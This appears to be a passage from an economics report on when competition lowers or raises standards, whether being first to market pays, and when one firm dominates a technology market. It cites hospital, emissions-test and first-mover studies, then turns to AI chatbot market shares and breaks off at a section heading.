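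In 2006, the government began requiring that every patient have a choice of five hospitals, and it regulated prices instead of leaving them to bargaining (NBER, *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*). Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, used the reform to study 162 hospitals, each with about 68,000 discharges a year. Where competition was more feasible, patients were less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost the same.

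A made-up example shows why the price rule might matter. Suppose an operation costs a hospital £2,600, plus £100 for extra nursing that would save some lives. If a purchasing agency can see the price but not the death rate, a hospital that cuts the extra nursing can offer a lower price and win the contract. Its rivals then have to cut nursing too or lose patients.

Now suppose the government sets the price at £3,000, so hospitals can no longer win contracts by cutting nursing to lower their bids. A hospital with 1,000 patients makes £400 on each. If it spends the extra £100 on nursing, it makes £300 on each and needs a third more patients to make the same profit. An isolated hospital won't find them, because local patients already have nowhere else to go. A hospital with four others in reach might, if patients can tell which one is better, and competition would then reward the extra nursing.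 At a price of £2,650, though, a hospital that spent the extra £100 would lose £50 on every patient, so attracting more of them wouldn't help.

A commentator for the Health Foundation objects that the hospital studies relied on routine administrative records and made dubious assumptions, such as that researchers could fully adjust death rates for how ill the patients were. On this view, competition may have had a marginal benefit at best. The objection applies about equally to the harm found in the 1990s, since Propper's teams also used heart-attack deaths. The contrast between the two periods also doesn't isolate the effect of the price rule. Gaynor and colleagues note that the 2006 reform also gave patients information about quality and waiting times, which could have helped regardless of prices.

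A fixed price isn't enough by itself to keep standards up, because New York also fixes the price of an emissions test. When suppliers can't compete on price, they compete on whatever else customers value. Hospital patients want to survive the operation, among other things, while car owners want their cars to pass the test. Bennett and colleagues suggest that holding prices low may even have encouraged the cheating by removing an honest way to compete.

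### Does competition make people less moral?

In all these cases, competition changed what people gained by behaving badly. It might also weaken their scruples, and a large set of experiments has tested whether competition affects moral behaviour in general.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked research teams to design online experiments testing whether competition affects moral behaviour, each with a competitive and a non-competitive version. They ran 45 of the designs and randomly assigned 18,123 participants among them. On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations. At that effect size, a random participant from a competitive version would behave better than one from a non-competitive version about 48 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect.

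Results varied across designs far more than chance would explain. The standard deviation of the true effects across designs was between 0.17 and 0.19, about twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Individually, most designs showed no clear effect, seven or eight showed harm at the usual 5 percent level, and two showed an improvement. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly also showed no clear harm on average.

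This is weak support for the idea that competition corrupts people in general. The details of a particular market are a better guide to what competition will do there.

### What decides the direction

The cases differ in what suppliers competed on, who could observe the quality of the work and who suffered when it was poor.

| | What suppliers competed on | Who could observe quality | Who bore the harm | Standards under more competition |
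|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Emissions tests** | A pass | The garage, and often the car owner | Everyone who breathes the air | Fell |
| **Corporate bond ratings** | A high rating | Investors, but only years later | Investors | Fell, though researchers dispute this |
| **Protein structures** | Finishing first | Any specialist | Later researchers | Fell |
| **Airlines after 1978** | Fares and routes | Inspectors more than passengers | Passengers | Unclear |
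| **Hospitals in the 1990s** | Price and waiting times | Hardly anyone outside the hospital | Patients | Fell |
| **Hospitals after 2006** | Quality and waiting times | Patients, in part | Patients | Rose |

The explanation that best fits these results is that standards depended on what suppliers competed on. Where standards fell, suppliers were winning business or credit through something other than good work, and good work made it harder to compete that way. Standards improved most clearly when the government stopped suppliers from competing on price and gave patients some way to choose by quality.

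Competition can lower standards even when people can observe quality. Anyone can look up a protein structure's quality scores, yet biologists still rushed because much of the credit depended on being first. When the harm falls on outsiders, better-informed customers can make things worse. A website that accurately ranked New York's garages by pass rate would probably send more car owners to the garages that cheat.

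Six cases can't establish a law, particularly when one identifies the pattern after seeing the results. They also don't show how common the harm is, since researchers tend to study industries where they already suspect a problem. Bennett and colleagues themselves list ordinary markets where competition improved service, such as supermarkets and car dealers, which keep more goods in stock when they have rivals nearby.

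## Does being first to market pay?

The biologists who rushed their protein structures were competing for credit, but a company that rushes a product to market usually wants a first-mover advantage, which is a lasting gain in profit, market share or survival from entering before others. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026), business schools and consultants in the 1970s and early 1980s taught that being first to market was the way to win. Researchers have since become much less sure. One well-known later study found that nearly half of pioneers fail, while another found that pioneers outlive the firms that follow them. Both findings can be right because the studies compared different sets of firms.

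### Why a pioneer might keep its lead

A pioneer is the first firm to sell in a product category. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery asked what could stop later firms from catching up with the pioneer.

The first firm in a market may have a technical lead. A firm that has made something for longer has usually learned to make it better or more cheaply, and it may hold patents or keep its methods secret. It may also control scarce inputs, such as raw materials or good locations, although Lieberman wrote in a 2010 encyclopedia entry, *first mover advantage*, that such control seldom helps much in practice.

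Switching costs, meaning the money, time or data a customer loses by changing supplier, can also favour the first firm. Airlines create them on purpose with frequent-flyer programmes, but they can arise unplanned, as when a company has trained its staff on one supplier's software. Buyers' habits have a similar effect, since someone who has tried the first brand and found that it works has little reason to risk trying the second. Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), cite a study of discount grocery chains in Trondheim, Norway, where the pioneer kept an advantage even though the chains' stores were essentially alike.

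They later added network effects, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. They advise readers to be suspicious when somebody claims a first-mover advantage without naming a plausible mechanism.

### Why a follower might do better

Copying is cheaper than inventing. Lieberman and Montgomery cite Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 percent of what the pioneer had spent, and had duplicated 60 percent of them within four years. If Alder, one of the two battery makers from the earlier example, spends $100 million developing a new battery and Birch copies it for $65 million, Alder has to earn an extra $35 million from being first just to match Birch's profit.

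A follower also learns what customers want at other firms' expense. In many industries, firms try various designs until one suits most buyers at a reasonable cost. A firm that enters at about that point avoids paying for the designs that failed.

Finally, the technology may change. Docutel was early with automatic teller machines, but when banks began to need electronic transfers of funds, computer systems replaced its machines. Pioneers are often slow to react to such changes because they have money tied up in the old equipment or a new product would take sales from their existing one.

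Followers also enter markets sooner than they used to. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average time before a competitor appeared fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986.

### The missing pioneers

The early evidence strongly favoured pioneers. Much of it came from PIMS (profit impact of market strategies), a large business survey. *First to Market, First to Fail* (Gerard Tellis and Peter Golder, MIT Sloan Management Review, 1996) reports average market shares of about 30 percent for pioneers, 19 percent for early followers and 13 percent for late entrants.

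Kalyanaram, Robinson and Urban (1995), in *Order of Market Entry*, even reported a rule of thumb for packaged consumer goods and prescription ulcer drugs. The nth firm to enter gets roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

times the first firm's share. With four brands, that works out to about 36, 25, 21 and 18 percent of the market.

Only surviving firms could answer the surveys, which introduced survivorship bias. Leaving failed firms out of the sample makes the average result look better than what a new entrant can expect. PIMS also let each firm classify itself, and counted it as a pioneer if it said it was "one of the pioneers" in developing its type of product. About 52 percent of the firms said they were, including competitors selling the same thing.

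In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, relying as far as possible on articles and books written while each market was developing. Such sources can identify early leaders that later accounts overlook. For example, Golder and Tellis quote journalists from the 1960s who called Howard Johnson's the pioneer of restaurant franchising and the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains."

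Fourteen of the 50 categories, including soap and beer, were too old to have a clearly identifiable pioneer. In the other 36, 47 percent of pioneers had failed, meaning the brand was no longer sold in that category. The pioneers' mean market share was 10 percent, and only four still led their markets. Chux sold disposable diapers 11 years before Pampers, and MITS sold personal computers six years before IBM.

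It is possible to check how much of the gap between 10 and 30 percent comes from the dead. Nineteen of the 36 pioneers survived, with an average share of 19 percent. Counting the 17 failures as zero gives

$$\frac{19 \times 19\% + 17 \times 0\%}{36} \approx 10\%$$

Leaving out the failures accounts for nearly half of the gap. Golder and Tellis suspect that much of the rest arose because the surveys mistook early leaders for pioneers. An early leader is the firm with the largest market share while a category is growing. In their data, early leaders averaged a 28 percent share, almost exactly what the surveys reported for the firms they called pioneers.

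Early leaders entered on average 13 years after the pioneer. The average gap was 19 years in categories that began before the Second World War and five years in later ones. The 13-year figure is therefore not typical of modern markets, although people often quote it as if it were.

Golder and Tellis's choice of categories could have affected their results, although they deliberately included some that favoured pioneers. Even in seven categories with a famous supposed pioneer, such as Xerox or Polaroid, 29 percent of the true pioneers had failed. A more serious dispute is over how broadly to define a market. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines, after 3M, but Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered copying onto plain paper. Both positions are defensible, though any successful firm can be counted as a pioneer if the categories are narrow enough.

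### Better than whom?

Golder and Tellis found that only 8 percent of early leaders failed, compared with 47 percent of pioneers. This is weak evidence that a firm should wait, because early leaders are by definition the entrants that did well, and a firm that enters second can't choose to become one. For every success like Pampers, there may have been several followers that lost money, and a firm deciding whether to wait needs to know about them too.

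Robinson and Min (2002) used the Thomas Register, an American buying guide for industrial goods, to compare the survival of 167 pioneers with that of the 267 firms that entered next in the same markets. After five years, 87 percent of the pioneers and 70 percent of these early followers were still in business in that market. After ten years, the figures were 66 percent and 48 percent.

Part of the pioneers' success came from having no competitors at first, typically for about three years. When Robinson and Min counted from the year the first follower arrived, the ten-year gap shrank from 18 percentage points to 7. They still found a significant benefit from pioneering after allowing for differences such as firm size and industry growth.

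Their sample also leaves out some failures, though, because it includes only markets that lasted at least ten years. That excludes firms that pioneered something hardly anybody wanted, which are the pioneers most likely to fail. The Register also divides markets finely, with separate categories for aircraft lights, airport lights and aisle lights, so a pioneer may be just the first maker of a new sort of light, who takes less of a risk than the first maker of a personal computer.

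This difference seems to matter for survival. Min's dissertation, *Order of market entry and survival risk*, found that 184 pioneers survived significantly better than 298 early followers when the product was an incremental improvement. When the product was really new, 55 pioneers did no better than 101 early followers, although a sample of that size could miss a modest difference.

| | Who counted as a pioneer | Whom they were compared with | Result for pioneers |
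|---|---|---|---|
| **PIMS surveys** | Surviving firms that described themselves as pioneers | Surviving followers | 30% share, against 19% and 13% |
| **Golder and Tellis** | The first firm to sell, whether or not it survived | Early leaders | 10% share, against 28% |
| **Robinson and Min** | The first firm in a narrow industrial market that lasted | The next firms to enter | 66% survived ten years, against 48% |

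The survival figures for pioneers hardly conflict, because Golder and Tellis measured their 53 percent survival rate over several decades in most cases, while Robinson and Min followed their firms for only ten years.

### Share is not profit

A pioneer starts with the whole market, so it will have a large share for a while even if the venture is a mistake. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 1997 analysis by VanderWerf and Mahon, who found that studies that measured market share were far more likely to find an advantage to being first. When they excluded those studies and some others with doubtful designs, they found no evidence that pioneers did better.

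Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage*, found that pioneers could sell more or charge more than later entrants, but on average their extra costs exceeded the extra revenue. Pioneers were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that.

Boulding and Christen describe this as a long-term disadvantage, but being first might still be worthwhile. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the first 13 years of a steady income make up about 71 percent of its present value, so a firm could sensibly accept lower profits later in return for higher profits now. However, their data came from PIMS, which left out pioneers that had gone out of business.

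None of these comparisons fully separates the effect of entering first from the effect of being a capable firm. A firm may enter early because it is capable, and would have done well anyway. Boulding and Christen tried to adjust for this statistically. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Cirik and Makadok proposed in 2023 that researchers compare a pioneer's performance with how the same firm would have done had it not pioneered, which nobody can observe directly.

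### Network effects can hurt the pioneer

Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy (2004), in *First in, First out*, studied 45 office products and consumer durables and found that pioneers survived for less time on average where network effects were stronger, even though the first firm can start collecting users before anyone else. For radically new products and technologically intense ones, stronger network effects went with longer survival.

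One reason a pioneer might suffer, according to UCLA Anderson Review, is that it is hard to predict what people will want from a new kind of platform, and hard to change the platform later if the guess was wrong. The first users also get little from a product whose value depends on other users, so many people may prefer to wait until it is clear which version will win.

Compatibility helps explain the mixed results. *Survival in Markets with Network Effects* (Wang, Chen and Xie, 2009) used data from 45 markets. As Lieberman and Montgomery summarize its findings, strong network effects helped pioneers survive when a new product worked with the previous generation but not with rivals' products, because the pioneer could draw on existing users and keep them. Strong network effects hurt the pioneer when the new product worked with rivals' products but not with the previous generation, because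 the pioneer had to build a user base from nothing and competitors could then share it. For example, CBS launched a colour television system that couldn't receive black-and-white broadcasts, and it failed. Colour sets became popular only after RCA introduced a compatible system.

### When to go first

Lieberman, who retired in 2026, now thinks "on balance, first-movers don't do well." He told UCLA Anderson Review that nobody has solved the problem of the dead pioneers and that being first is better only in some circumstances. Luck plays a larger part than researchers like to admit.

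Whether being first pays probably depends most on the pace of technical change. If a product improves quickly and most buyers agree on what "better" means, a later firm can overtake the pioneer by offering a better one. Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra (2002), in *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, found that pioneers had lower shares and failed more often in categories where later technology was much better. Pioneers did worse where buyers cared most about quality, and better where buyers wanted variety and a firm could therefore keep the customers who liked its version.

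Followers still need to offer something new. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi's *Late Mover Advantage* (1998) studied 13 brands of medicine in two markets. In each market, an innovative latecomer overtook the pioneer. Latecomers that merely imitated had lower repeat purchase rates and less effective marketing than the pioneer.

The right choice also depends on the firm. Lieberman and Montgomery think that a large established company should usually let others explore a fundamentally new market and enter just before it starts growing fast. A start-up that waits would have to compete with such companies, so going first is often its best chance, though a risky one.

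The advice to large companies changes for a new generation of an existing product, because there is less uncertainty to wait out and an established firm can use what it already has. Samsung repeatedly brought out new generations of memory chips before its rivals, charged high prices while it had little competition, and spent the profits on developing the next generation. Being first in one round helped it to be first in the next, but this worked because Samsung was technically strong. Franco et al. (2009) argue that the benefit of moving early depends on a firm's technological competence, and their research on disk drives supports this.

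### What a few months are worth

Most of this research concerns leads of years, so it offers little direct evidence about a lead of a few months. Robinson and Min found that a longer lead improved a pioneer's chances of survival. But early followers did best when they entered about two years after the pioneer, which suggests that a firm a few months behind usually still has a chance. Robinson and Min think the best delay is probably shorter in faster markets.

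A manager can still estimate what a lead is worth. Suppose Alder can launch a new battery six months before Birch. Alder would earn $4 million a month while it is alone in the market and $2 million a month once Birch has a similar product. The lead itself is then worth 6 × ($4 million − $2 million) = $12 million.

Anything beyond that depends on how long the effects last. Say that some of the people who bought during those six months stay with Alder out of habit, and that this brings in an extra $12 million in the first year afterward. At an interest rate of 10 percent:

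- If the extra income continues forever, it is worth $120 million today.
- If it shrinks by a fifth each year, it is worth $40 million.
- If it continues for two years and then a new technology wipes it out, it is worth about $21 million.

The first assumption is rarely justified. Pioneers' advantages in market share usually decline, and in the post-war categories Golder and Tellis studied, the typical pioneer led for only five years. UCLA Anderson Review cites a study of European mobile operators in which the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in share and profit when the third generation arrived. So a manager who can't name a specific reason customers will stay should value a few months' lead at little more than the profit from those months.

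A temporary gain may still be enough to make a firm cut corners. In the earlier example, skipping safety tests did $10 million of damage to the firm that skipped them, which is less than the $12 million Alder would earn from the six months alone. The second claim in the argument about AI, that being first brings a lasting gain, is therefore stronger than the argument requires. But a temporary gain justifies much smaller risks than a permanent one would.

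However, managers act on what they believe a lead is worth, and they have often overestimated it. Lieberman and Montgomery describe how companies and investors in the 1990s raced to be first on the internet without thinking carefully about what would protect their position afterward. In a book excerpt published by MarketingProfs, Tellis and Golder warn that staking everything on being first too often leads companies to release incomplete and flawed products.

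## When does one firm end up with most of a technology market?

A small lead in quality or timing is worth far more in a winner-take-all market, where it brings most of the reward, than in a market that five firms will share. The market for personal computer operating systems was roughly winner-take-all for a long time. Web browsers have also tended to have one dominant supplier, though not always the same one.

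### Pay by rank

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen tried to explain why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. *New Paths to the Top* (Ackerman 2000) summarizes his argument. Listeners prefer the best singer even if the difference is slight, and recordings let that singer reach a huge audience at little extra cost, so a small difference in quality becomes a huge difference in income. Moshe Adler later argued that such income gaps can arise even between equally good performers. If people like to discuss music with other fans, they will listen to whoever is already popular, so small random differences in early sales can grow into large ones.

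Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued that this pattern had spread far beyond entertainment. In *Falling Behind*, Frank (2007) gives the example of tax software. Once buyers agreed that TurboTax was the best program, its rivals quickly disappeared, although it may have been only slightly better than the nearest one. Unlike a farmer, whose pay depends on how much wheat he grows, a software developer is paid largely according to rank.

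Frank and Cook mainly object that such markets attract too many contestants. In an essay for The American Prospect, Frank explains that people who enter a contest ignore how their entry lowers everyone else's chance of winning. Each additional contestant also improves the winning performance by less than the one before. The fastest runner in a school of 1,001 students is hardly any faster, on average, than the fastest in a school of 1,000.

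Suppose developing a product costs a firm $1 million, and the result is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $12 million. Buyers want only the best product, and its maker collects its full value. With n firms, the best product is worth 12n/(n + 1) million dollars on average. A third firm raises this average from $8 million to $9 million, which just covers its development cost, and each later firm adds less than the $1 million it spends. But each of n firms can expect to collect 12/(n + 1) million dollars, so firms keep entering until there are eleven and this amount has fallen to $1 million. Together they spend $11 million to get a product worth $11 million on average, whereas three firms would have produced an average gain of $6 million.

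The result depends on how much of the value the winner keeps. If buyers got two thirds and the winner one third, only three firms would enter, which is the right number. So Frank and Cook's complaint is strongest where the prize is large compared with the value the product adds for everyone else.

### The advantages of size

One reason a firm can pull ahead is that some products are expensive to develop but cheap to reproduce. The economist W. Brian Arthur reports in *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (1996) that the first disk of Windows cost Microsoft $50 million and each later one cost $3. At those figures, a firm that sells a million copies spends about $53 on each, while one that sells ten million spends about $8. The larger firm can therefore make a profit at a price that would lose the smaller one money.

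Low costs per copy favour one supplier only if most buyers want much the same thing. Films are expensive to make and cheap to copy, but many studios survive because people want to see more than one film.

A larger firm may also learn more from its users. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, call this a data network effect, in which people's use of a product generates information that improves it. A search engine can learn from which results people click on. How much this helps depends on how soon extra data stop being useful. As a statistical rule of thumb, halving the error in an estimate takes four times the data, so a search engine with nine times as many users might have errors a third as large. Both engines may already be so accurate on common searches that nobody notices the difference, but the smaller one may have almost nothing to learn from on rare searches.

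Switching costs, by contrast, tend to keep market shares where they are, even when three firms have a third each. In another of Arthur's examples, an airline that has trained its pilots and mechanics on Airbus planes only has to update their skills when it buys a newer Airbus. This helps Airbus keep its customers, but it helps Boeing in the same way. Switching costs matter most for concentration once something else has put one firm far ahead, and even then a newcomer can compete for people who haven't bought anything yet.

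### When people come for the other users

Network effects can concentrate a market more strongly. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes three sources of these effects. A telephone is more useful if more people have one. A computer is more useful if many people own the same kind, because developers will write more software for it. A common make of car is easier to get repaired.

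Suppose a messaging app's value to each user, in dollars a month, is its quality plus 10 times the share of people using it. Everybody uses an app of quality 20, so it is worth 30 to each of them. A new app has quality 24 and costs the same. It would be worth 34 if everybody moved to it, but the first person to move would have nobody to talk to and would get only 24. The new app would need a quality above 30, more than 10 above the old app's, to attract even that first user.

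Suppose a share s of people have moved. The new app is worth 24 + 10s and the old one 20 + 10(1 − s), and these are equal when s is 0.3. Below 30 percent, people go back to the old app, and above it everyone wants the new one. So there are two Nash equilibria, one with everyone on the old app and one with everyone on the new app, and all users prefer to be on the new app together. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody would want to leave the new app once everyone was there. Users will switch if they expect more than 30 percent of people to do so.

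Consumers' expectations can determine whether one firm dominates a market. In Katz and Shapiro's model, if consumers expect a seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. With different expectations, the same products and costs can lead to a market with several firms.

The newcomer could also pay people to join. The first user would need slightly more than $6 a month, but the payment shrinks as others join and reaches zero at 30 percent. America Online did this by giving away services and built a lead of more than 4.5 million subscribers, although Arthur wrote in 1996 that it was not yet clear whether the company could profit from them.

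Two other changes remove the barrier more cheaply. The first is to make the apps compatible, so that users of either can message users of the other. Each app is then worth its quality plus 10, however many people use it. The 10 no longer affects the choice, so people choose the new app, which is worth 24, over the old one, which is worth 20. Email works like this, since people can write to one another whichever provider they use.

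The other change is multi-homing, which means using several competing suppliers at once. Suppose each user would give up $1 a month to avoid the nuisance of running two apps, and the new app's extra quality comes from features people can use alone. Somebody who installs the new app and keeps the old one for messages gets 24 + 10 − 1 = 33, which is more than 30. Once everybody has done this, everybody can be reached on the new app, so people can delete the old one without losing touch with anyone.

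The table shows how much better the new app must be to win its first user when everyone is on the old one. The switching cost is the trouble of moving old messages and photos, valued here at $3 a month.

| | No switching cost | Switching cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate networks, one app each** | More than 10 | More than 13 |
| **Compatible apps** | More than 0 | More than 3 |
| **Separate networks, both apps at once** | More than 1 | More than 1, since nobody has to move anything |

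Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility with rivals' products, even when it would make society better off. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

### Winning by accident

Arthur argues in his best-known article, published in 1989, that when a market could settle on any of several products, chance may decide which. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everybody uses it, and which side that is might depend on where a dog happened to run into the road.

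In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each purchase makes a technology more valuable to later buyers. Suppose a buyer's preference is worth 5 and each earlier purchase adds 0.1. At first, everybody buys their favourite, and the lead moves back and forth at random. But if B gets 51 purchases ahead, its lead is worth 5.1, so even buyers who prefer A choose B, and nobody buys A again. With these numbers, it takes about 2,600 purchases on average (51 squared) for one technology to get that far ahead, and either is equally likely to win.

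Even someone who knew every buyer's preferences couldn't predict the winner. Arthur also points out that a small subsidy to the loser would come too late to change the outcome, and that the winner may not be the technology that would have served people best in the long run.

In this highly simplified model, nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut prices to attract early buyers, and buyers don't consider what others will do later. The value of extra users also grows without limit. If it stopped growing at 4, it could never outweigh a preference worth 5, and A and B would share the market forever.

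### Did the wrong keyboard win?

The standard example of a market stuck with an inferior product is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged his typewriter's keys so that the metal typebars would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and competitors were bringing out designs that avoided jamming.

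Touch typing then developed on QWERTY machines. Typists learned the layout that most employers had, which gave employers more reason to buy QWERTY machines. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists couldn't easily relearn one, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a rival layout in 1932, and David reports Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. David concludes that competition standardized the industry on the "wrong system."

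Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments, the ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards. They found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout, and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative.

Three ergonomic studies estimated that Dvorak is between 2.3 and 6.2 percent faster than QWERTY. Someone who types four hours a day and becomes 5 percent faster saves about 11 minutes a day. If relearning takes 100 hours, the time saved would take about two years of working days to make up for it, compared with the Navy's ten days. The Independent Institute argues that if retraining isn't worthwhile, keeping QWERTY is efficient and the market hasn't failed. This is a good answer to whether typists should switch now, but it doesn't show that the market chose well in the 1890s, when far fewer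 people had learned to type.

Margolis and Liebowitz have also argued that ownership and contracts can solve many of the problems that economists blame on network effects. The owner of a better messaging app, for example, can pay the first users to join. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites a laboratory study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan that found no cases of people staying with an inferior product over time, though a laboratory can't reproduce decades of habit.

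Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument about keyboards. David himself wrote that his story was only illustrative and didn't show how common such cases are. But a good product can also end up as a market's single winner, so this dispute has little bearing on whether one firm will dominate.

The typewriter is a poor example of one firm dominating a market, because rival makers offered the winning QWERTY layout too. IBM had a similar experience a century later. It let other companies build copies of its personal computer, and according to Arthur, the design took over the market while IBM got a small share of the profits. Microsoft did much better because it owned DOS, the operating system those computers ran.

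### Leaders who lost their place

The operating system CP/M came before DOS and was well established by 1979, but it fell behind after Microsoft agreed in 1980 to supply DOS for IBM's computers. Prodigy, an early online service, also lost its lead, which Arthur blames on its passivity in building up subscribers. He estimates that a new product often has to be two or three times better in some respect to displace one that has locked in its market.

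The browser market has changed leaders more than once. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026), in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, report that three quarters of internet users had adopted Netscape within four months of its launch in December 1994. Microsoft then bundled its own browser, Internet Explorer, free with Windows and restricted Netscape's distribution. Internet Explorer began to win while it was still slightly inferior to Netscape. The American government later won an antitrust case over Microsoft's tactics. Google launched Chrome in 2008, and it overtook Internet Explorer by around 2012.

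Most people used only one browser at a time, so there was usually one clear leader. But different browsers opened mostly the same pages, so people gained little from using the same browser as others, and those who switched lost little more than their bookmarks. A company with a faster browser or a better way of distributing one could therefore replace the leader.

Search and social networks are harder to interpret. *W. Brian Arthur*, a Santa Fe Institute page about his work, lists Google against Yahoo and AltaVista, and Facebook against Myspace, as examples of a firm getting ahead and then dominating. But the losers in both cases had started earlier, and Myspace had its own network to protect it. People could keep their Myspace page while they tried Facebook, which probably helped Facebook. Trying another search engine is easier still, yet Google has stayed ahead for two decades. Easy switching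 helps a rival only if it offers something better. Azoulay and colleagues note that competitors understood Google's search technology throughout its rise, and they credit Google's success to good execution, continuous innovation and network effects.

### Conditions for a single lasting winner

One firm is likely to take most of a technology market, and keep it, to the extent that the following are true:

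1. **Most buyers want the same thing.** If tastes differ by more than the advantages of size are worth, several products survive.
2. **Size keeps helping.** Costs per customer, network effects or learning from data must go on favouring the larger firm until it has most of the market. If they level off at a fifth of the market, there is room for five firms.
3. **Rival products don't work together.** With compatible products, a newcomer's customers get the benefit of everybody else's network.
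4. **People use one product at a time.** Multi-homing lets a newcomer build up its network before anyone has to give up the old one.
5. **Switching costs are high.**
6. **A firm owns whatever wins.** Otherwise a design may take over the market while many firms share the profits, as with QWERTY.
7. **The advantage carries over to the next technology.** A firm that has to start again with each new generation can lose everything when one arrives.

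If being larger gives a firm no advantage, the other conditions hardly matter, because there is no reason for one firm to pull far ahead. Compatibility and multi-homing matter most when the leader's advantage comes from its network, and much less when it comes from lower costs.

The last condition separates a lasting winner from a series of temporary ones. A large market share isn't enough to identify a lasting winner, since Netscape's lead was temporary even though it had three quarters of internet users. Arthur himself thinks a product's hold on its market lasts only as long as one wave of technology, but a company can stay ahead by moving its users to a new product. Microsoft used cheap upgrades and bundling to move its 60 million DOS users to Windows and then to Windows 95, while Netscape had no comparable business to fall back on.

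If the winner of a race will keep its lead, the firm that comes second in the decisive round loses the profits of that round and every later one. If winners are temporary, the losing firm can try again with the next technology, but firms are tempted to cut corners again in each new round.

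## Does the first or best AI developer take most of the market?

No company leads every part of the AI market. By some measures, OpenAI's ChatGPT still gets most everyday chatbot use, but its share of users has fallen. Among software developers, who pay to build AI into their products, the leading model tends to change every few months.

ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and had 100 million monthly users within two months. It was not the first chatbot, but it introduced most people to the technology. If an early lead were enough to win a market permanently, ChatGPT should have won the chatbot market.

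### How large is ChatGPT's share?

Recent estimates of ChatGPT's share of chatbot use range from under half to more than four fifths, and they measure use in different ways. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, counts the daily users of seven chatbot phone apps worldwide. It names no funder and uses data from Sensor Tower, a company that sells estimates of app use. Sensor Tower's own *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) counts the separate people who use each chatbot on a phone or on the web, and Digital Applied (2026) gives that count over time. *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) covers visits to chatbots' websites, as estimated by Similarweb, which sells data about them. The newest estimate, from a firm called Graphite, combines website visits and app sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

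| Measure | Source | ChatGPT's earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Daily users of seven phone apps** | Cohen and colleagues | 89% (May 2023) | 79% (December 2025) |
| **Separate people, on phones or the web** | Digital Applied | 65% (December 2024), 53% (December 2025) | 46% (May 2026) |
| **Visits to chatbot websites** | Similarweb | 76% (June 2025) | 53% (May 2026) |
| **Web and app sessions at six chatbots** | EconoTimes | | 81% (September 2026) |

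For December 2025, the first measure is 79 percent and the second is 53 percent, although both use Sensor Tower's data. They differ partly because people use some chatbots much more often than others. Somebody who opens ChatGPT 30 times a month and Google's Gemini once counts as one user of each. In this example, ChatGPT has half of the users but 97 percent of the sessions.

According to Cohen and colleagues, 43.5 percent of ChatGPT's monthly app users opened it on a given day, compared with 17 percent for Gemini. ChatGPT had about 6.5 times as many daily users as Gemini, but those percentages imply that it had only about 2.5 times as many monthly users.

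Estimates of market share also depend on whether they count app or website use. Claude, made by Anthropic, is popular on the web, so a count of phone apps misses many of its users. A count of website visits misses app use, which has become much more intense while web traffic has stagnated, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*.

Even as ChatGPT's share fell, its daily app users rose from 122 million to 392 million over the period that Cohen and colleagues studied. Based on the shares they report, ChatGPT accounted for about three quarters of the seven apps' combined gain in daily users. Its website visits then stayed roughly flat in the year to May 2026, while its rivals' visits grew.

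Cohen and colleagues also looked at 15 major launches by six companies. The total number of daily users grew after every launch, by an average of 13.7 percent in 30 days. When OpenAI released a model, for example, Claude's user base grew as well. The market grew by roughly 4 percent in an average month, so launches coincided with unusually fast growth. But some of the 30-day periods overlapped, and the launches may not have caused the growth. Cohen and colleagues expect coexistence to become harder when growth slows, because companies will then have to win new customers from competitors.

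User share is also a poor guide to revenue. In December 2025, Claude had about 0.5 percent of daily app users and Gemini about 12.5 percent, but Claude's app brought in more money because its users paid over 40 times as much on average.

### Do people stay with the first chatbot they try?

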